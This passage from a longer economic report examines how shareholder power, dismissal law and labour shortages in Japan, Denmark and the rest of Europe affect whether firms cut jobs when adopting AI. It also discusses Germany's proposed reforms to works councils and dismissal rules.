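Shareholders have gained more control over Japan's large companies since the robot boom of the 1980s, while the courts are still almost as strict about dismissals. Japan is therefore a rough test of whether changing governance alone affects how firms treat workers. Profitable companies now pay thousands of older employees to leave, and some of the largest plan to hire fewer graduates. AI has probably played only a small part in either, and a labour shortage hides much of the effect that shareholder pressure might otherwise have.

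### How shareholders gained power

The main-bank system weakened in the 1990s, after share prices collapsed and many borrowers stopped repaying their loans. Banks sold shares in their customers to raise cash, and a 2001 law limited how many they could keep. By common estimates, cross-shareholdings fell from around a third of the stock market's value in the early 1990s to around a tenth by the late 2010s. Foreign investors bought many of these shares, and their holdings rose from about 5% of the market in 1990 to about 30% today.

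In 2015 the financial regulator and the Tokyo Stock Exchange introduced a corporate governance code, which listed companies must follow or explain why they do not. Companies were expected to appoint at least two independent directors and to justify the shares they held in one another. A 2018 revision put pressure on them to reduce these holdings, and under a 2021 revision companies in the exchange's top section were expected to fill a third of their board seats with independent directors. In 2023 the exchange told companies to pay more attention to their share prices, because about half of those in the top section were worth less on the market than the net assets in their accounts.

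Activist investors now campaign regularly in Japan, where they had little hope of winning a vote when banks and suppliers held most of the shares. In the American data of Falato and colleagues, activists were the type of owner most strongly linked to job losses. But Japan has not entirely copied the American system, since most chief executives still rise through the company.

Employment changed too, but the timing does not fit the reforms well. The share of Japanese employees who were non-regular rose from about a fifth in 1990 to about a third by 2005, and has stayed at around 37% since the mid-2010s, so most of the increase came before the governance code. The increase coincided with the rise in foreign ownership, but also with a long slump and with laws that let firms use agency workers in more jobs, so shareholders may have had little to do with it.

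### Plans to hire fewer graduates

Large Japanese companies recruit many of their future managers straight from university, and the recruits all start in April. In spring 2026 Kyodo News asked 111 leading companies about their graduate hiring for April 2027. Twenty-five, or 23%, planned to hire fewer graduates, according to News On Japan's *AI Reshapes Japan’s Job Market*. That share was 11 percentage points higher than a year earlier, and for the first time in five years more companies planned to cut graduate hiring than to increase it.

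Some of the 25 said they were hiring more experienced people instead, but digitalisation and efficiency featured more prominently. *変化する新卒採用の実態と展望*, a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research (Takasu and Tamura, 2026), includes generative AI among these efficiency measures. Neither account gives the number of companies that named AI as the reason. Digitalisation can also mean replacing paper forms with ordinary software, so the number is probably well below 25.

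Two other news organisations surveyed similar groups of companies and got more balanced results, as reported in HR Brew's *Just 19% of large companies in Japan plan to hire new graduates* and Jiji Press' *20 Pct of Major Japan Firms to Increase Spring 2027 Recruits* (2026).

| Survey | Major companies asked | Hiring more graduates in 2027 | Hiring fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyodo News | 111 | 16% | 23% |
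| Yomiuri Shimbun | 111 | 19% | 18% |
| Jiji Press | 100 | 21% | 21% |

The two groups in the Kyodo survey differ by about seven companies, which is too few to show a turning point. Individual companies' hiring plans also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The homebuilder Daiwa House, for example, plans to double its intake to about 400 after hiring as few people as possible during a reorganisation.

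Takasu and Tamura point out that in two larger surveys, of 301 employers and 1,018 companies, clearly more employers planned to increase graduate hiring than to cut it. The same was true in a third survey, of 4,110 companies, although the gap has been narrowing in recent years.

In October 2026, *"AI 효율화"⋯日기업 22%, 3년 뒤 채용 축소 검토* (Choi, 2026) reported that 22% of Japanese companies were considering hiring fewer people within three years because of AI, starting with back-office and repetitive work. The same companies also wanted to hire more people for data and IT work. The article attributes the 22% figure to a survey but doesn't name the organisation that ran it or give the number of companies that replied, so the figure deserves little weight.

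A few employers openly attribute hiring cuts to AI. Takasu and Tamura cite the president of the financial group SBI, who said the group would cut recruitment because of AI and hire only outstanding candidates. They also cite a survey of 779 personnel managers in which about 40% expected graduate hiring to fall as AI spreads. Many more companies seem to expect AI to reduce hiring than have already cut it for that reason.

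### Why companies still want graduates

Young Japanese graduates are in a much stronger position than the American workers whose employment has lagged in occupations exposed to AI. According to Jiji Press' *Japan’s New Univ. Graduate Employment Rate Holds at 98 Pct* (2026), 98.0% of the students who graduated in March 2026 and wanted a job had one by 1 April. Companies have 1.62 openings for each job-seeking graduate of 2027, slightly above the 30-year average of 1.56. Starting pay rose 16.4% between 2021 and 2025, much faster than pay in general. The market shows some signs of cooling, since students now hold fewer job offers on average, according to News On Japan's *Japan’s Job Market Shifts With Economy*.

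Takasu and Tamura give two reasons why AI has not caused an American-style fall in entry-level hiring in Japan. The first is the labour shortage. The second is that American firms usually hire beginners to do a particular job straight away, whereas large Japanese firms expect to train them and move them between jobs for decades. If software can do a beginner's work, the American firm loses its reason to hire, but the Japanese firm still needs recruits to train as managers for the 2040s. If they are right, long-term employment helps entrants as well as incumbents. German works councils and American unions, by contrast, appear to have protected incumbents partly at the expense of entrants.

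Japan's history gives reason to doubt that the need for future managers will protect graduate hiring. Companies had the same need in the recession of the late 1990s, but they largely kept their regular staff and cut recruitment. Figures from the Recruit Works Institute show that openings fell from 675,200 for the graduates of 1998 to 407,800 for those of 2000, a drop of 40% in two years. Long-term employment seems to help graduates when companies are short of people and to hurt them when companies have too many, so it could quickly start to hurt them if demand for office work fell sharply.

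### Early retirement at profitable companies

A Japanese company that wants fewer regular employees usually offers them money to leave. About 70% of the companies that made such offers in the year to March 2026 were profitable, according to News On Japan's *Japanese Companies Turn To Early Retirement*. At Mitsubishi Electric, 4,700 employees applied to leave. Shipbuilders and petrochemical firms also paid people to leave in the 1970s, but they were responding to a collapse in growth.

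Dismissal law explains why companies pay employees to leave. A profitable company would struggle to convince a court that it needed to cut staff, but it does not have to if employees agree to go. The courts were already strict in the 1980s, however, so the law does not explain why profitable companies now want fewer employees.

Shareholder pressure and the age of the workforce are both plausible explanations. Many companies hired heavily during and after the boom of the late 1980s, and now have many employees in their fifties and sixties but fewer younger ones. Where pay rises with seniority, these older employees are also expensive. Even without outside shareholders to satisfy, a company run by career managers might have wanted to correct that imbalance. Comparing companies with similar workforces but different owners would help separate the two explanations. News On Japan lists efficiency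 gains from AI as a further reason, alongside the move from conventional to electric cars and other changes in what companies produce.

The payments can be large. Katsuo Okada, a 57-year-old who had worked in sales at a big company for 34 years, received two years' salary on top of his normal retirement benefits. That is more than the average layoff costs in Britain and less than in Germany, according to Coatanlem and Coste's estimates, but one package doesn't show what Japanese firms pay on average. Okada, who had worried about his future at the company, then applied for nearly 100 jobs without an offer before finding work at an accounting office in his home town.

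### Panasonic's 12,000 job cuts

In May 2025 the electronics group Panasonic announced that it would cut about 10,000 jobs, half of them in Japan and half abroad. The number eventually grew to about 12,000, according to News On Japan's *Panasonic Bets on AI as Data Centers Become New Growth Engine*. That equals almost 7% of the more than 180,000 people the group now employs. If the total includes cuts overseas, the 12,000 can't all be volunteers for early retirement, although some accounts describe them that way.

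Panasonic was profitable when it announced the plan. Its president, Yuki Kusumi, said the aim was to make its businesses competitive enough to grow again, as well as to lower fixed costs. It has also sold its car electronics business to a company owned by an American investment fund, and its kitchen and bathroom business to the manufacturer YKK.

Kusumi describes AI as a market for Panasonic's products. The group makes batteries that back up AI servers, components that steady their power supply and materials for their circuit boards. Demand from data centres may have made its weaker businesses look less attractive, but Kusumi admitted that the company had not fully foreseen the scale of that demand. There is no good evidence that Panasonic cut jobs because software could do the work of the people who left.

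Shareholder pressure fits the case better. Kusumi said the group's share price had risen sharply because investors expected better results, and that Panasonic had yet to justify those expectations. He thought investors had welcomed the sales of businesses and the benefits of the restructuring. In the 1980s a company like Panasonic would have had friendlier shareholders and, by Koshiro's account, would have cared more about growth than about returns. But we can't tell from one company what would have happened under different owners, and Panasonic would still have faced equally strong competitors.

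### Labour shortage and shallow use of AI

Japan had 1.2 job openings for every registered job seeker in the year to March 2026, and unemployment averaged 2.6%, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Job Availability Down for 3rd Year in FY 2025* (2026). News On Japan's *Japan's Labor Shortage Pushes Small Businesses to the Brink* reports that a record 240 companies went bankrupt because of the labor shortage in the following six months, over half of them because of rising staff costs. When workers are this scarce, many employers would keep their staff regardless of who owned the company.

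But the shortage does not cover every kind of worker. Restaurants advertise for part-timers and get no applicants, while Okada could barely get an interview. An office worker displaced by AI might also struggle to get interviews, even though Japan has more vacancies than job seekers.

Japanese companies have also not used AI very intensively. A Reuters survey of 219 firms in July and August 2026 found that 16% had introduced it company-wide and about 60% used it only in some departments or in other limited ways, according to ifeng's *外媒调查* (2026). A manager at a wholesaler with company-wide AI said employees used it only for tasks such as preparing documents.

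Other figures vary enormously, depending on whom the survey asks and what it counts as use.

| Who uses AI in Japan | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using generative AI for at least one task, in a government report | 86.4% |
| Firms with more than 1,000 employees, in a survey of 10,312 firms | 63.6% |
| All firms in the same survey | 34.5% |
| Workers who use AI in their jobs | 8.4% |

The government figure, also from ifeng, compares with 90.9% for the United States and 91.6% for Germany. The next two figures are from the research company Teikoku Databank, via the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), and the last is from another Thai site, bangkokbiznews (2026). A firm can count as a user even if only a few employees use the software, so Japan may lag more in how much work firms give AI than in how many firms have tried it. Software that mostly drafts documents gives managers little reason to dismiss anyone.

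In a survey of 1,003 executives and managers at firms with at least 500 employees, over 70% reported that AI had reduced working time, but fewer than 10% reported higher sales or profits, according to Cloud Watch's *企業のAI活用効果、「工数削減」は7割超も「売上・利益増」は1割未満* (2026). In finance, the saved time goes into extra work, with employees working more intensively for the same hours, according to Kashiwamura's *IA y productividad en el sector financiero* (2026).

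This looks much like so-so automation, unlike the cheaper robots that Adachi and colleagues linked to higher sales and more jobs. If AI keeps saving time without raising sales, companies will need fewer people to do the same business, and only the shortage of workers will keep employment from falling.

### Which workers have protection

Japan seems to have no equivalent of the American payroll study, which tracked employment by age and by exposure to AI. The nearest official evidence is a quarterly labour ministry survey, which reports the percentage of workplaces adding regular staff minus the percentage cutting them. For the first quarter of 2026, the figure was +6 across all industries and +14 in information and communications, but −5 in finance and insurance. Language models can do much of the work in both information and finance, so AI exposure alone cannot explain the difference between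 them. Finance employers also expected their figure to return to +3 in the next quarter. Because the survey counts workplaces, it would not show whether a company had replaced two beginners with two experienced engineers.

Regular employees in mid-career are probably the safest group, because their employer would find it hard to dismiss them and can usually move them to other work. Employees in their fifties have the same legal rights, but they are the people companies most want to buy out, and few other employers will pay them as much.

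Graduates looking for work have no job for the law to protect, so they depend entirely on companies' demand for new employees. In the Kyodo survey, 66 of the 111 companies expected AI to take over at least a tenth of their current work by about 2030. Asked which groups it would affect, 53 companies chose graduates and younger employees, 49 chose mid-career employees and team leaders, and 45 chose managers.

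Non-regular workers ranked first, with 56. The margin is small, but these workers have the least protection of anyone already in a job. When a temporary contract ends, the employer can often decline to renew it. Since 2013, workers who have spent more than five years on such contracts with one employer have had the right to a permanent one, which also gives some employers a reason to let them go before they reach that point. A company whose AI takes over clerical work could let these contracts expire without paying for early retirement, and its regular workforce would look as secure as before.

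## Denmark and the rest of Europe: job protection and AI adoption

Denmark shows how employees fare when they have influence over a company but little protection against dismissal. It has strong unions and employee directors, yet firms can dismiss people cheaply, whereas Germany and Japan both make it hard to dismiss regular staff. Danish firms adopted AI early, and up to the end of 2024 AI had no measurable effect on the pay or hours of the workers who used it. Elsewhere in Europe, strict dismissal rules seem to slow the spread of AI, but there is little evidence that they change what happens to workers once firms adopt it.

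### Flexicurity

In Danish companies with at least 35 employees, the staff can elect about a third of the board. Around two-thirds of Danish employees belong to a union. But by Coatanlem and Coste's estimates, a layoff costs a Danish company less than half what it costs an American one, measured in months of pay. Danes who lose their jobs can receive up to 90% of their former pay for up to two years if they belong to an unemployment insurance fund, and the state helps them retrain and look for work. Economists call this combination of easy dismissal and generous support flexicurity.

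Denmark caps its unemployment benefit, so a programmer or lawyer who loses their job receives a much smaller share of their former pay than a cleaner does. Flexicurity may therefore do least for well-paid office workers, whose tasks AI can often do.

Canton (2026) points out in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* that flexicurity moves part of the risk of technological change from individual firms to society. That should make Danish firms more willing to adopt AI, including the so-so automation that high dismissal costs would deter. Danish managers also care about labour costs, since those with business degrees lowered workers' pay, as their American counterparts did.

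### Chatbots in 11 Danish occupations

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect early, including software developers, office clerks, customer-support staff, journalists and teachers. They invited 115,000 people to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 usable answers each time. The second survey covered 7,000 workplaces. The economists then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

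By then, about 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots and only 6% banned them. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a business version and provided training, 93% of workers had tried one at work, 28% used one daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users. But they already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the economists compared how much each group's pay changed after that date. They made the same comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not.

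| Who was compared | Outcome | Result up to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users | Pay and hours | No clear difference; an average effect above 2% is unlikely |
| Users and non-users | Moving to a new occupation | Users moved more often |
| Workplaces with and without encouragement | Total hours worked | No clear difference; an effect above 2% is unlikely |
| Workplaces with and without encouragement | Early-career workers' share of jobs | No clear difference; an effect above a third of a percentage point is unlikely |
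| Workplaces with and without encouragement | Hours of people employed there before ChatGPT, including those who later left | No clear difference |

Even daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day saw no change in pay. Chatbots had no clear effect on pay in any of the 11 occupations, including teaching, where unions negotiate pay centrally, and software development, where many workers negotiate their own. When the economists asked users directly, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

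Most users (85%) spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these tasks were new, such as lawyers writing rules for using AI and teachers checking homework for signs of it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% said AI had given them extra work.

An earlier version of the study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects on pay and hours larger than 1% and put the average time saving at 3%. The 2026 version reaches the same conclusion about pay and hours, but its claim is slightly weaker because it only rules out effects larger than 2%. It also gives more attention to changes of occupation. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other employed Danes. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI, because people often change occupation to earn more whether or not they use chatbots.

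### Young Danes

Young workers lost ground in several of these occupations in Denmark, as they did in the United States. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the early-career share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated how much of this the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots could explain if each had experienced the largest fall consistent with the data:

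0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

That is less than a quarter of the decline. At the American firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, by contrast, AI adoption was associated with a clear fall in junior employment. National institutions could explain the difference, but so could different definitions of an adopter. The American adopters had advertised for specialists to build AI into their operations, whereas many of the Danish ones had only encouraged staff to use a chatbot.

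The Danish comparison would also miss a firm that stopped recruiting because it expected AI to do the work later. If that firm did not yet encourage chatbot use, it would count as a non-adopter, and its reduced hiring would make the adopters look better. In American payroll data, the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations widened after mid-2025. The Danish records end before then, when AI was much less capable, so they may miss a similar change.

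High dismissal costs can't explain why Danish firms kept their staff. Unions or employee directors might, but the study does not compare workplaces with and without them. A simpler explanation is that the chatbots of 2024 did not save enough time for firms to replace anyone. Saving 3% of Denmark's standard 37-hour week frees about 67 minutes per worker, and firms cannot easily combine the minutes saved by different workers to eliminate a job.

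### The transatlantic gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured how far Europe lags behind the United States in AI adoption. They surveyed workers in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, and also used official surveys of firms.

| Measure of AI use | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI in their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% on average, from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain |
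| Share of all working hours spent using it, early 2026 | 5.2% | Roughly half the American figure in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands; less than a third in Germany, France and Italy |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% in the European Union |
| Firms using AI for any purpose, 2025 | 17% (November) | 20% in the European Union (early in the year) |

The two surveys in the last row asked different questions, which may be why Europe appears to be ahead. The European survey listed eight technologies, which probably reminded firms of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. Bick and colleagues estimate that about 34% of American firms would have counted as AI users under the European definition, compared with more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Sweden and Finland.

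They then calculated how much of the gap in workers' AI use came from differences in countries' mix of workers and firms. For example, graduates are on average 25 percentage points more likely than other workers to use AI. If, hypothetically, graduates' share of a country's workforce were 10 points lower than in the United States, that alone would explain about 2.5 points of the country's gap.

The average gap over the two survey rounds was 10.9 points. Differences in education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 points, or 55%. Occupation, industry and firm size explained about twice as much as education, age and sex. The six factors together explained Sweden's entire gap but none of Britain's. With an American mix of workers and firms, Britain would have used AI even less.

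This fits poorly with the idea that liberal economies adopt AI faster because of their institutions. Britain, a liberal economy, lags for reasons the calculation does not explain, while Sweden, a coordinated one, has no unexplained lag. But the calculation may understate the influence of institutions. Hall and Soskice argued that a country's institutions help determine which industries succeed there, so some of what the calculation attributes to industry mix could be an effect of the regime.

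### Management practice

Bick and colleagues also asked workers whether their employer rewarded individual performance, promoted people for performance rather than length of service, and acted when someone consistently did poor work. Workers whose answers scored one standard deviation higher on an index of these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. American workers had the highest average score. Adding a measure of whether employers encouraged AI use accounted for nearly all of the gap between the United States and Europe.

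Institutions partly shape how companies are managed, so management is not an alternative to the institutional explanation. Dismissal law affects what an employer can do about poor work, and a custom of lifetime employment affects whether promotion depends on seniority. A German or Japanese company could score badly on this index because it keeps its promises to staff. Encouragement from managers is also hardly an independent cause, because a manager who urges staff to use AI has already decided to adopt it. It doesn't explain why more American managers have made that decision.

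### Stricter dismissal rules and AI use

Canton used a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere to compare firms' use of technology with an OECD index of how strictly their countries regulate collective dismissals. The comparison controlled for each firm's productivity, industry, size, exports and difficulty finding skilled staff. A one-point increase in strictness was associated with a 9.5-percentage-point lower probability of using AI.

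The differences were widest among large firms, as Canton's model of restructuring costs would suggest. AI use rises with firm size everywhere, but more steeply in countries with looser rules. Start-ups, which have few existing jobs to rearrange, were much more likely to use AI.

Canton argues that strict dismissal rules deter firms from adopting technologies that require them to reorganise, but not technologies they can simply add. The result for cloud computing supports this, since its link with dismissal rules was only 1.9 points and not statistically significant. The result for digital security does not support it, because security software seldom makes anyone redundant, yet its use was 9.9 points lower under stricter rules, a slightly larger gap than for AI. Firms in countries with strict rules may be less digitally advanced for reasons largely unrelated to those rules. Because the rules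 vary by country, thousands of firms also provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Cette and colleagues dealt with part of this problem using data on 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. If strict hiring and firing rules discourage AI adoption, they should do so most in industries with high staff turnover. They therefore multiplied the strictness of each country's rules by each industry's staff turnover in the United States. A general lack of digital skills in Italy, say, would not affect the result unless it was worse in high-turnover industries.

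Where strict rules coincided with high turnover, fewer firms used AI extensively, meaning at least three of the technologies in the survey. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined measure was associated with a decrease of about 0.54 standard deviations in extensive use. But the measure had no clear link with the share of firms using no AI. Job protection may therefore limit how much firms do with AI more than whether they try it. For example, a company can give its staff a chatbot without changing anyone's job, but automating claims handling, from reading the letters to making the payments, would change many jobs.

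This method removes everything that affects a whole country equally, including any effect that strict rules have on all industries alike, so it cannot show how much faster AI would spread if a country loosened its law. Cette and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

Even basic figures on AI use are uncertain. Canton reports that about 13% of Dutch firms use AI, whereas the figure is about 34% in Bick and colleagues' European data. The European data exclude firms with fewer than 10 employees, which may explain some of the difference. Still, Canton found less AI use under stricter job protection, and so did Cette and colleagues, who used a different survey and method. Strict dismissal rules probably slow adoption in large firms, though by an uncertain amount.

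### Giving employees a say

Employees' influence over decisions does not seem to slow AI adoption in the same way. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. On average, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, with country figures ranging from under 3% to about 25%. Workers in occupations that suit AI were more likely to use it, and this link was stronger among those who had a say in workplace decisions.

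Having a say in decisions differs from having a works council or a seat on the board, and employers tend to consult skilled staff, who take up new tools more readily anyway. But Findeisen and colleagues likewise found no clear sign that German works councils kept firms from adopting robots. Together with Denmark's high adoption, this suggests that the cost of dismissal does more than employees' influence to discourage firms from using AI.

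Henseke also looked for signs that AI was adding tasks to people's jobs or removing them, and found no detectable effect. The Danish workers did report new tasks, but those workers were in the occupations most exposed to AI and answered several months later.

### Higher productivity without job losses

European firms that become more productive with AI could either produce more or employ fewer people. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States for the European Investment Bank. Successful firms may adopt AI because they can afford it, so the economists predicted each European firm's adoption from the rate among similar American firms, much as the German and American robot studies used purchases in other countries.

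Researchers estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4%. Heise's *Economically significant* reports that they found no job losses, that some employees at firms using AI earned more, and that the gains depended heavily on training staff. A firm with 1,000 employees that became 4% more productive could produce the same output with about 962 people. Since the firms did not cut jobs, they apparently produced more instead, much as Japanese manufacturers did when robots became cheaper.

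A rise in demand on both sides of the Atlantic could distort the result, as it could in those robot studies. The researchers warn that the result may hold only for the period they studied. It may also depend on the technology, since Bick and colleagues describe the bank's survey data as covering big data analytics, software that firms used long before chatbots.

A study described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found no overall difference in productivity between firms that used AI and those that did not, although AI users in technology sectors more often reported gains. It found no sign that AI had led to job losses.

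Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and employment across industries in Europe or the United States. They found that European industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 points more productivity growth in recent years. For AI to explain all of that difference, it would have to make each firm using it 20% to 50% more productive, assuming those firms were of average size. That is far above the bank's estimate of 4%, so much of the extra growth probably had other causes.

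None of this shows that European job protection prevented job losses. Aldasoro and colleagues used American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI, not to compare what happened to workers in Europe and the United States. The absence of job losses in Europe would be evidence that its rules protected workers only if similar American firms had cut jobs after adopting the same technology.

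### The trade unions' reply

*Employment Protection Works*, by the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD (TUAC), rejects the claim that strict dismissal rules hold back AI investment. It attributes Europe's lag to fragmented capital markets, scarce venture capital and weaker links between universities and industry. It also argues that secure jobs encourage investment in firm-specific skills, which raise productivity.

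The argument about capital persuasively explains why few leading AI developers are European. It is less persuasive about AI use, which Canton and Cette and colleagues measured. A French insurer does not need venture capital to subscribe to a chatbot, and subscriptions cost about the same in Europe as in the United States.

The argument about training has more support. Cette and colleagues found that AI use was higher in industries with more computer training and specialists, and the European Investment Bank study linked training to larger gains. German plants with works councils trained more of their staff when they installed robots. Cette and colleagues held training constant when they estimated the effect of dismissal rules. If secure jobs lead firms to train people, and trained people make better use of AI, their estimate leaves out this benefit and makes job protection look worse than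 it is.

But the benefit of training does not seem large enough to offset the effect of strict rules on AI adoption. Canton found less AI use where protection was stricter, even without controlling for training beyond whether firms could find skilled staff. In Bick and colleagues' surveys, workers used AI more if their employers encouraged it or supplied the tools, but training made no such difference. Training may therefore help firms get more out of AI without making them adopt it sooner.

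TUAC also cites an OECD study of Italy's 2015 reform, which loosened dismissal rules for firms with more than 15 employees. Productivity at these firms rose by an average of 1% a year over five years, while labour's share of income fell by up to 0.7%. TUAC takes this to mean that employers received the gains. If productivity here means output per worker and 0.7% is the total fall, the figures suggest otherwise:

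1.01⁵ × 0.993 ≈ 1.044

Average pay per worker would still have risen by about 4.4%, compared with a productivity gain of 5.1%. The example only slightly supports TUAC's claim that weaker protection shifts income towards owners, and it counts against the claim that deregulation does nothing for productivity. It also leaves out the harm to people who lost their jobs.

### When slow adoption looks like protection

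A country can have few job losses from AI because its rules protect workers or because its firms hardly use AI. Suppose that firms using AI intensively need 20% fewer clerks. If 40% of clerks work at such firms in one country and 10% in another, clerical employment falls by 8% in the first and 2% in the second (all figures invented). Clerks at these firms are equally at risk in both countries, so the smaller loss in the second is not evidence of better job protection.

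Workers in Germany, France and Italy spend less than a third as much of their working time using AI as Americans do. Steady employment in those countries may reflect this low use, so it is weak evidence that dismissal law or codetermination shields people from AI. Denmark's figures are more informative because so many of its firms use AI. They show little harm to workers up to 2024, even though dismissing workers costs Danish firms little.

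Delay can still help workers. Older employees get time to retire and younger ones to choose another trade, and firms are less likely to dismiss people for software that turns out not to work. But if foreign competitors use AI to lower their prices, a European firm that delays may lose customers and cut jobs without having automated anything. Those cuts are unlikely to be attributed to AI, either by its managers or in official statistics.

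## Proposals to change how firms decide about AI and jobs

Firms that automate often cut hiring before they dismiss anyone, but most proposals to influence how they use AI concern people who already have jobs. German unions want works councils to have more say over AI, while the German government plans to make some employees easier to dismiss. A paper on company law urges boards to give employees more weight, and two American senators want large companies to report the jobs that AI replaces. The German bill on dismissal has advanced furthest and would affect new hires most, because it would let firms keep them on temporary contracts for up to four years.

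### More say for German works councils

A German works council can already delay AI that could monitor employees, but it cannot reject software on the grounds that it would replace them. In 2022 the DGB, Germany's trade union federation, drafted a new Works Constitution Act that would give councils a binding say over staff planning, including how many people a company intends to employ. A council could then bargain over posts that the company plans to leave empty, as well as over dismissals.

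The BDA, the main employers' federation, wants to narrow councils' rights. It has long argued that an employer should need the council's agreement only for systems meant to monitor staff, not for every system that could do so. This change would remove most of councils' bargaining power over AI.

The governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats has avoided choosing between the two. In July its leaders agreed on a reform programme, the Koalitionsausschuss' *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026). They promised to let companies introduce software and updates more simply and quickly, in keeping with works councils' rights, and asked unions and employers to suggest by mid-October how to do this. Klengel, the labour lawyer at the unions' research foundation, said on a podcast, Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Koalitionsausschuss* (2026), that he took the promise to mean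 councils would keep their present rights, but admitted that others could read it differently.

In December the two federations agreed a joint position on the opportunities AI offers the economy, but not on the role of codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). The government will therefore probably have to impose a compromise or leave the law as it is. Unions have found it easier to agree on general principles. In November the service workers' union ver.di and a research institute published ten principles for combining innovation with employees' interests, but they do not bind any employer (Fraunhofer IAO, *Gute Arbeit mit KI*, 2026).

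The evidence on robots partly supports the unions. Findeisen and colleagues found that works councils helped existing workers stay at their plants, and found no clear sign that the councils deterred firms from buying robots. But employers mainly complain about speed, which the study did not measure. A six-month delay matters less for a welding robot that will last ten years than for software updated every few weeks.

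More power for works councils might not help entrants either. A say over staff planning would let a council demand that a company keep recruiting, but current employees elect the council, and they may prefer to give up those vacancies to protect their own jobs. Plants with councils already seem to have hired fewer people when they installed robots.

### Thresholds and company boards

AI could also weaken codetermination by shrinking the workforce, because many German employee rights depend on how many people a company employs. If a company with 2,100 employees replaced 200 of them with software, it would fall below the 2,000-employee threshold, and the employees' share of supervisory board seats could drop from half to a third.

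Slides published by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2026) suggest counting jobs done by AI towards the workforce thresholds for codetermination. This would stop a company from avoiding codetermination by automating jobs, but lawmakers would first have to decide how many workers a piece of software counts as. That would be difficult when one system does a small part of many people's jobs.

The government's draft labour bill deals with a more common way to avoid equal representation. A German company can become a European company (SE) while it is small and keep its existing board structure as it grows. The draft states that five out of six large SEs lack equal board representation, which affects 480,000 employees, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schweitzer will Arbeitsrecht reformieren* (2026). Klengel welcomed the coalition's promise to close this loophole, but warned that a new company form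 planned by the European Union could open a much larger one.

This reform would change who controls companies, whereas works council rights affect particular decisions. Its effect on how firms use AI is hard to predict because the best German study of employee directors covered few companies where those directors held half the board seats.

### Germany's plans for dismissal law

The German cabinet approved the labour bill on 18 November (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Regierung erleichtert Befristungen von Jobs*, 2026), but parliament still has to pass it. The table shows the two changes that matter most for whether firms replace workers with AI. The source for the current limits on temporary contracts is Covington's *Could German Employment Law Become Significantly More Employer Friendly* (2026).

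| | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary contracts for which the employer gives no special reason | Up to two years, with three extensions | Up to four years, with six extensions, for people hired by the end of 2030 |
| Employees earning about €180,000 a year or more | The employer generally needs a legally valid reason to dismiss them | The employer can end the job by paying severance, without giving a reason |

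The rule for high earners copies an existing one for bank staff whose decisions create large financial risks. It could not take effect before 2028 because of a twelve-month transition period, according to *Kündigungsschutzreform* (2026). If courts calculate severance as they do under the banking rule, most high earners would get up to 12 months' pay, and older ones with long service up to 18. Coatanlem and Coste put the average cost of a German layoff at 31 months' pay, so the cost of dismissing a high earner could fall by more than half.

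But the rule would cover only about 0.27% of employees. Klengel said the coalition had also discussed lower thresholds, some of which would have included programmers and skilled workers in the pharmaceutical industry. The version in the bill leaves out nearly all the clerks, programmers and customer-service staff whose work AI can do.

The labour minister, Alexander Schweitzer, defended the bill as a way to keep jobs in Germany and encourage hiring. The argument that looser rules speed up AI adoption comes mainly from economists. Canton found less AI use where dismissal rules were stricter, as did Cette and colleagues. Coatanlem and Coste want looser protection for high earners so that companies can abandon failed projects more cheaply. But Canton's measure covers collective dismissals, while the bill's rule for high earners concerns individual ones. An insurer that wanted to automate its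 claims department would still face nearly the same costs as before, so this rule is unlikely to speed up AI adoption much. The law firm Härting, in *The German Government's Labour Law Reforms*, also thinks that many of the coalition's proposals affect few employers or add little to what they can already do.

Klengel mainly objects that when the economy is weak, companies will use looser rules to dismiss people, not to hire them. The coalition also plans a tax break on severance pay, which would be larger the sooner someone found a new job. Klengel criticised this plan because it could subsidise dismissals. The tax break could matter more for AI-related job cuts than the rule for high earners, since it would not be limited to the best paid. It would help companies such as SAP persuade people to leave voluntarily. Klengel prefers retraining, and approved of the coalition's plan to give the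 Federal Employment Agency a larger role in moving people from one job to the next.

The same programme calls for nearly all federal authorities to cut their staff by 8%, partly through digitalisation. Klengel doubted that civil servants would be keen to introduce systems meant to replace them. The plan also shows that an employer can want to replace people with software without shareholders demanding it.

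### Temporary contracts for new recruits

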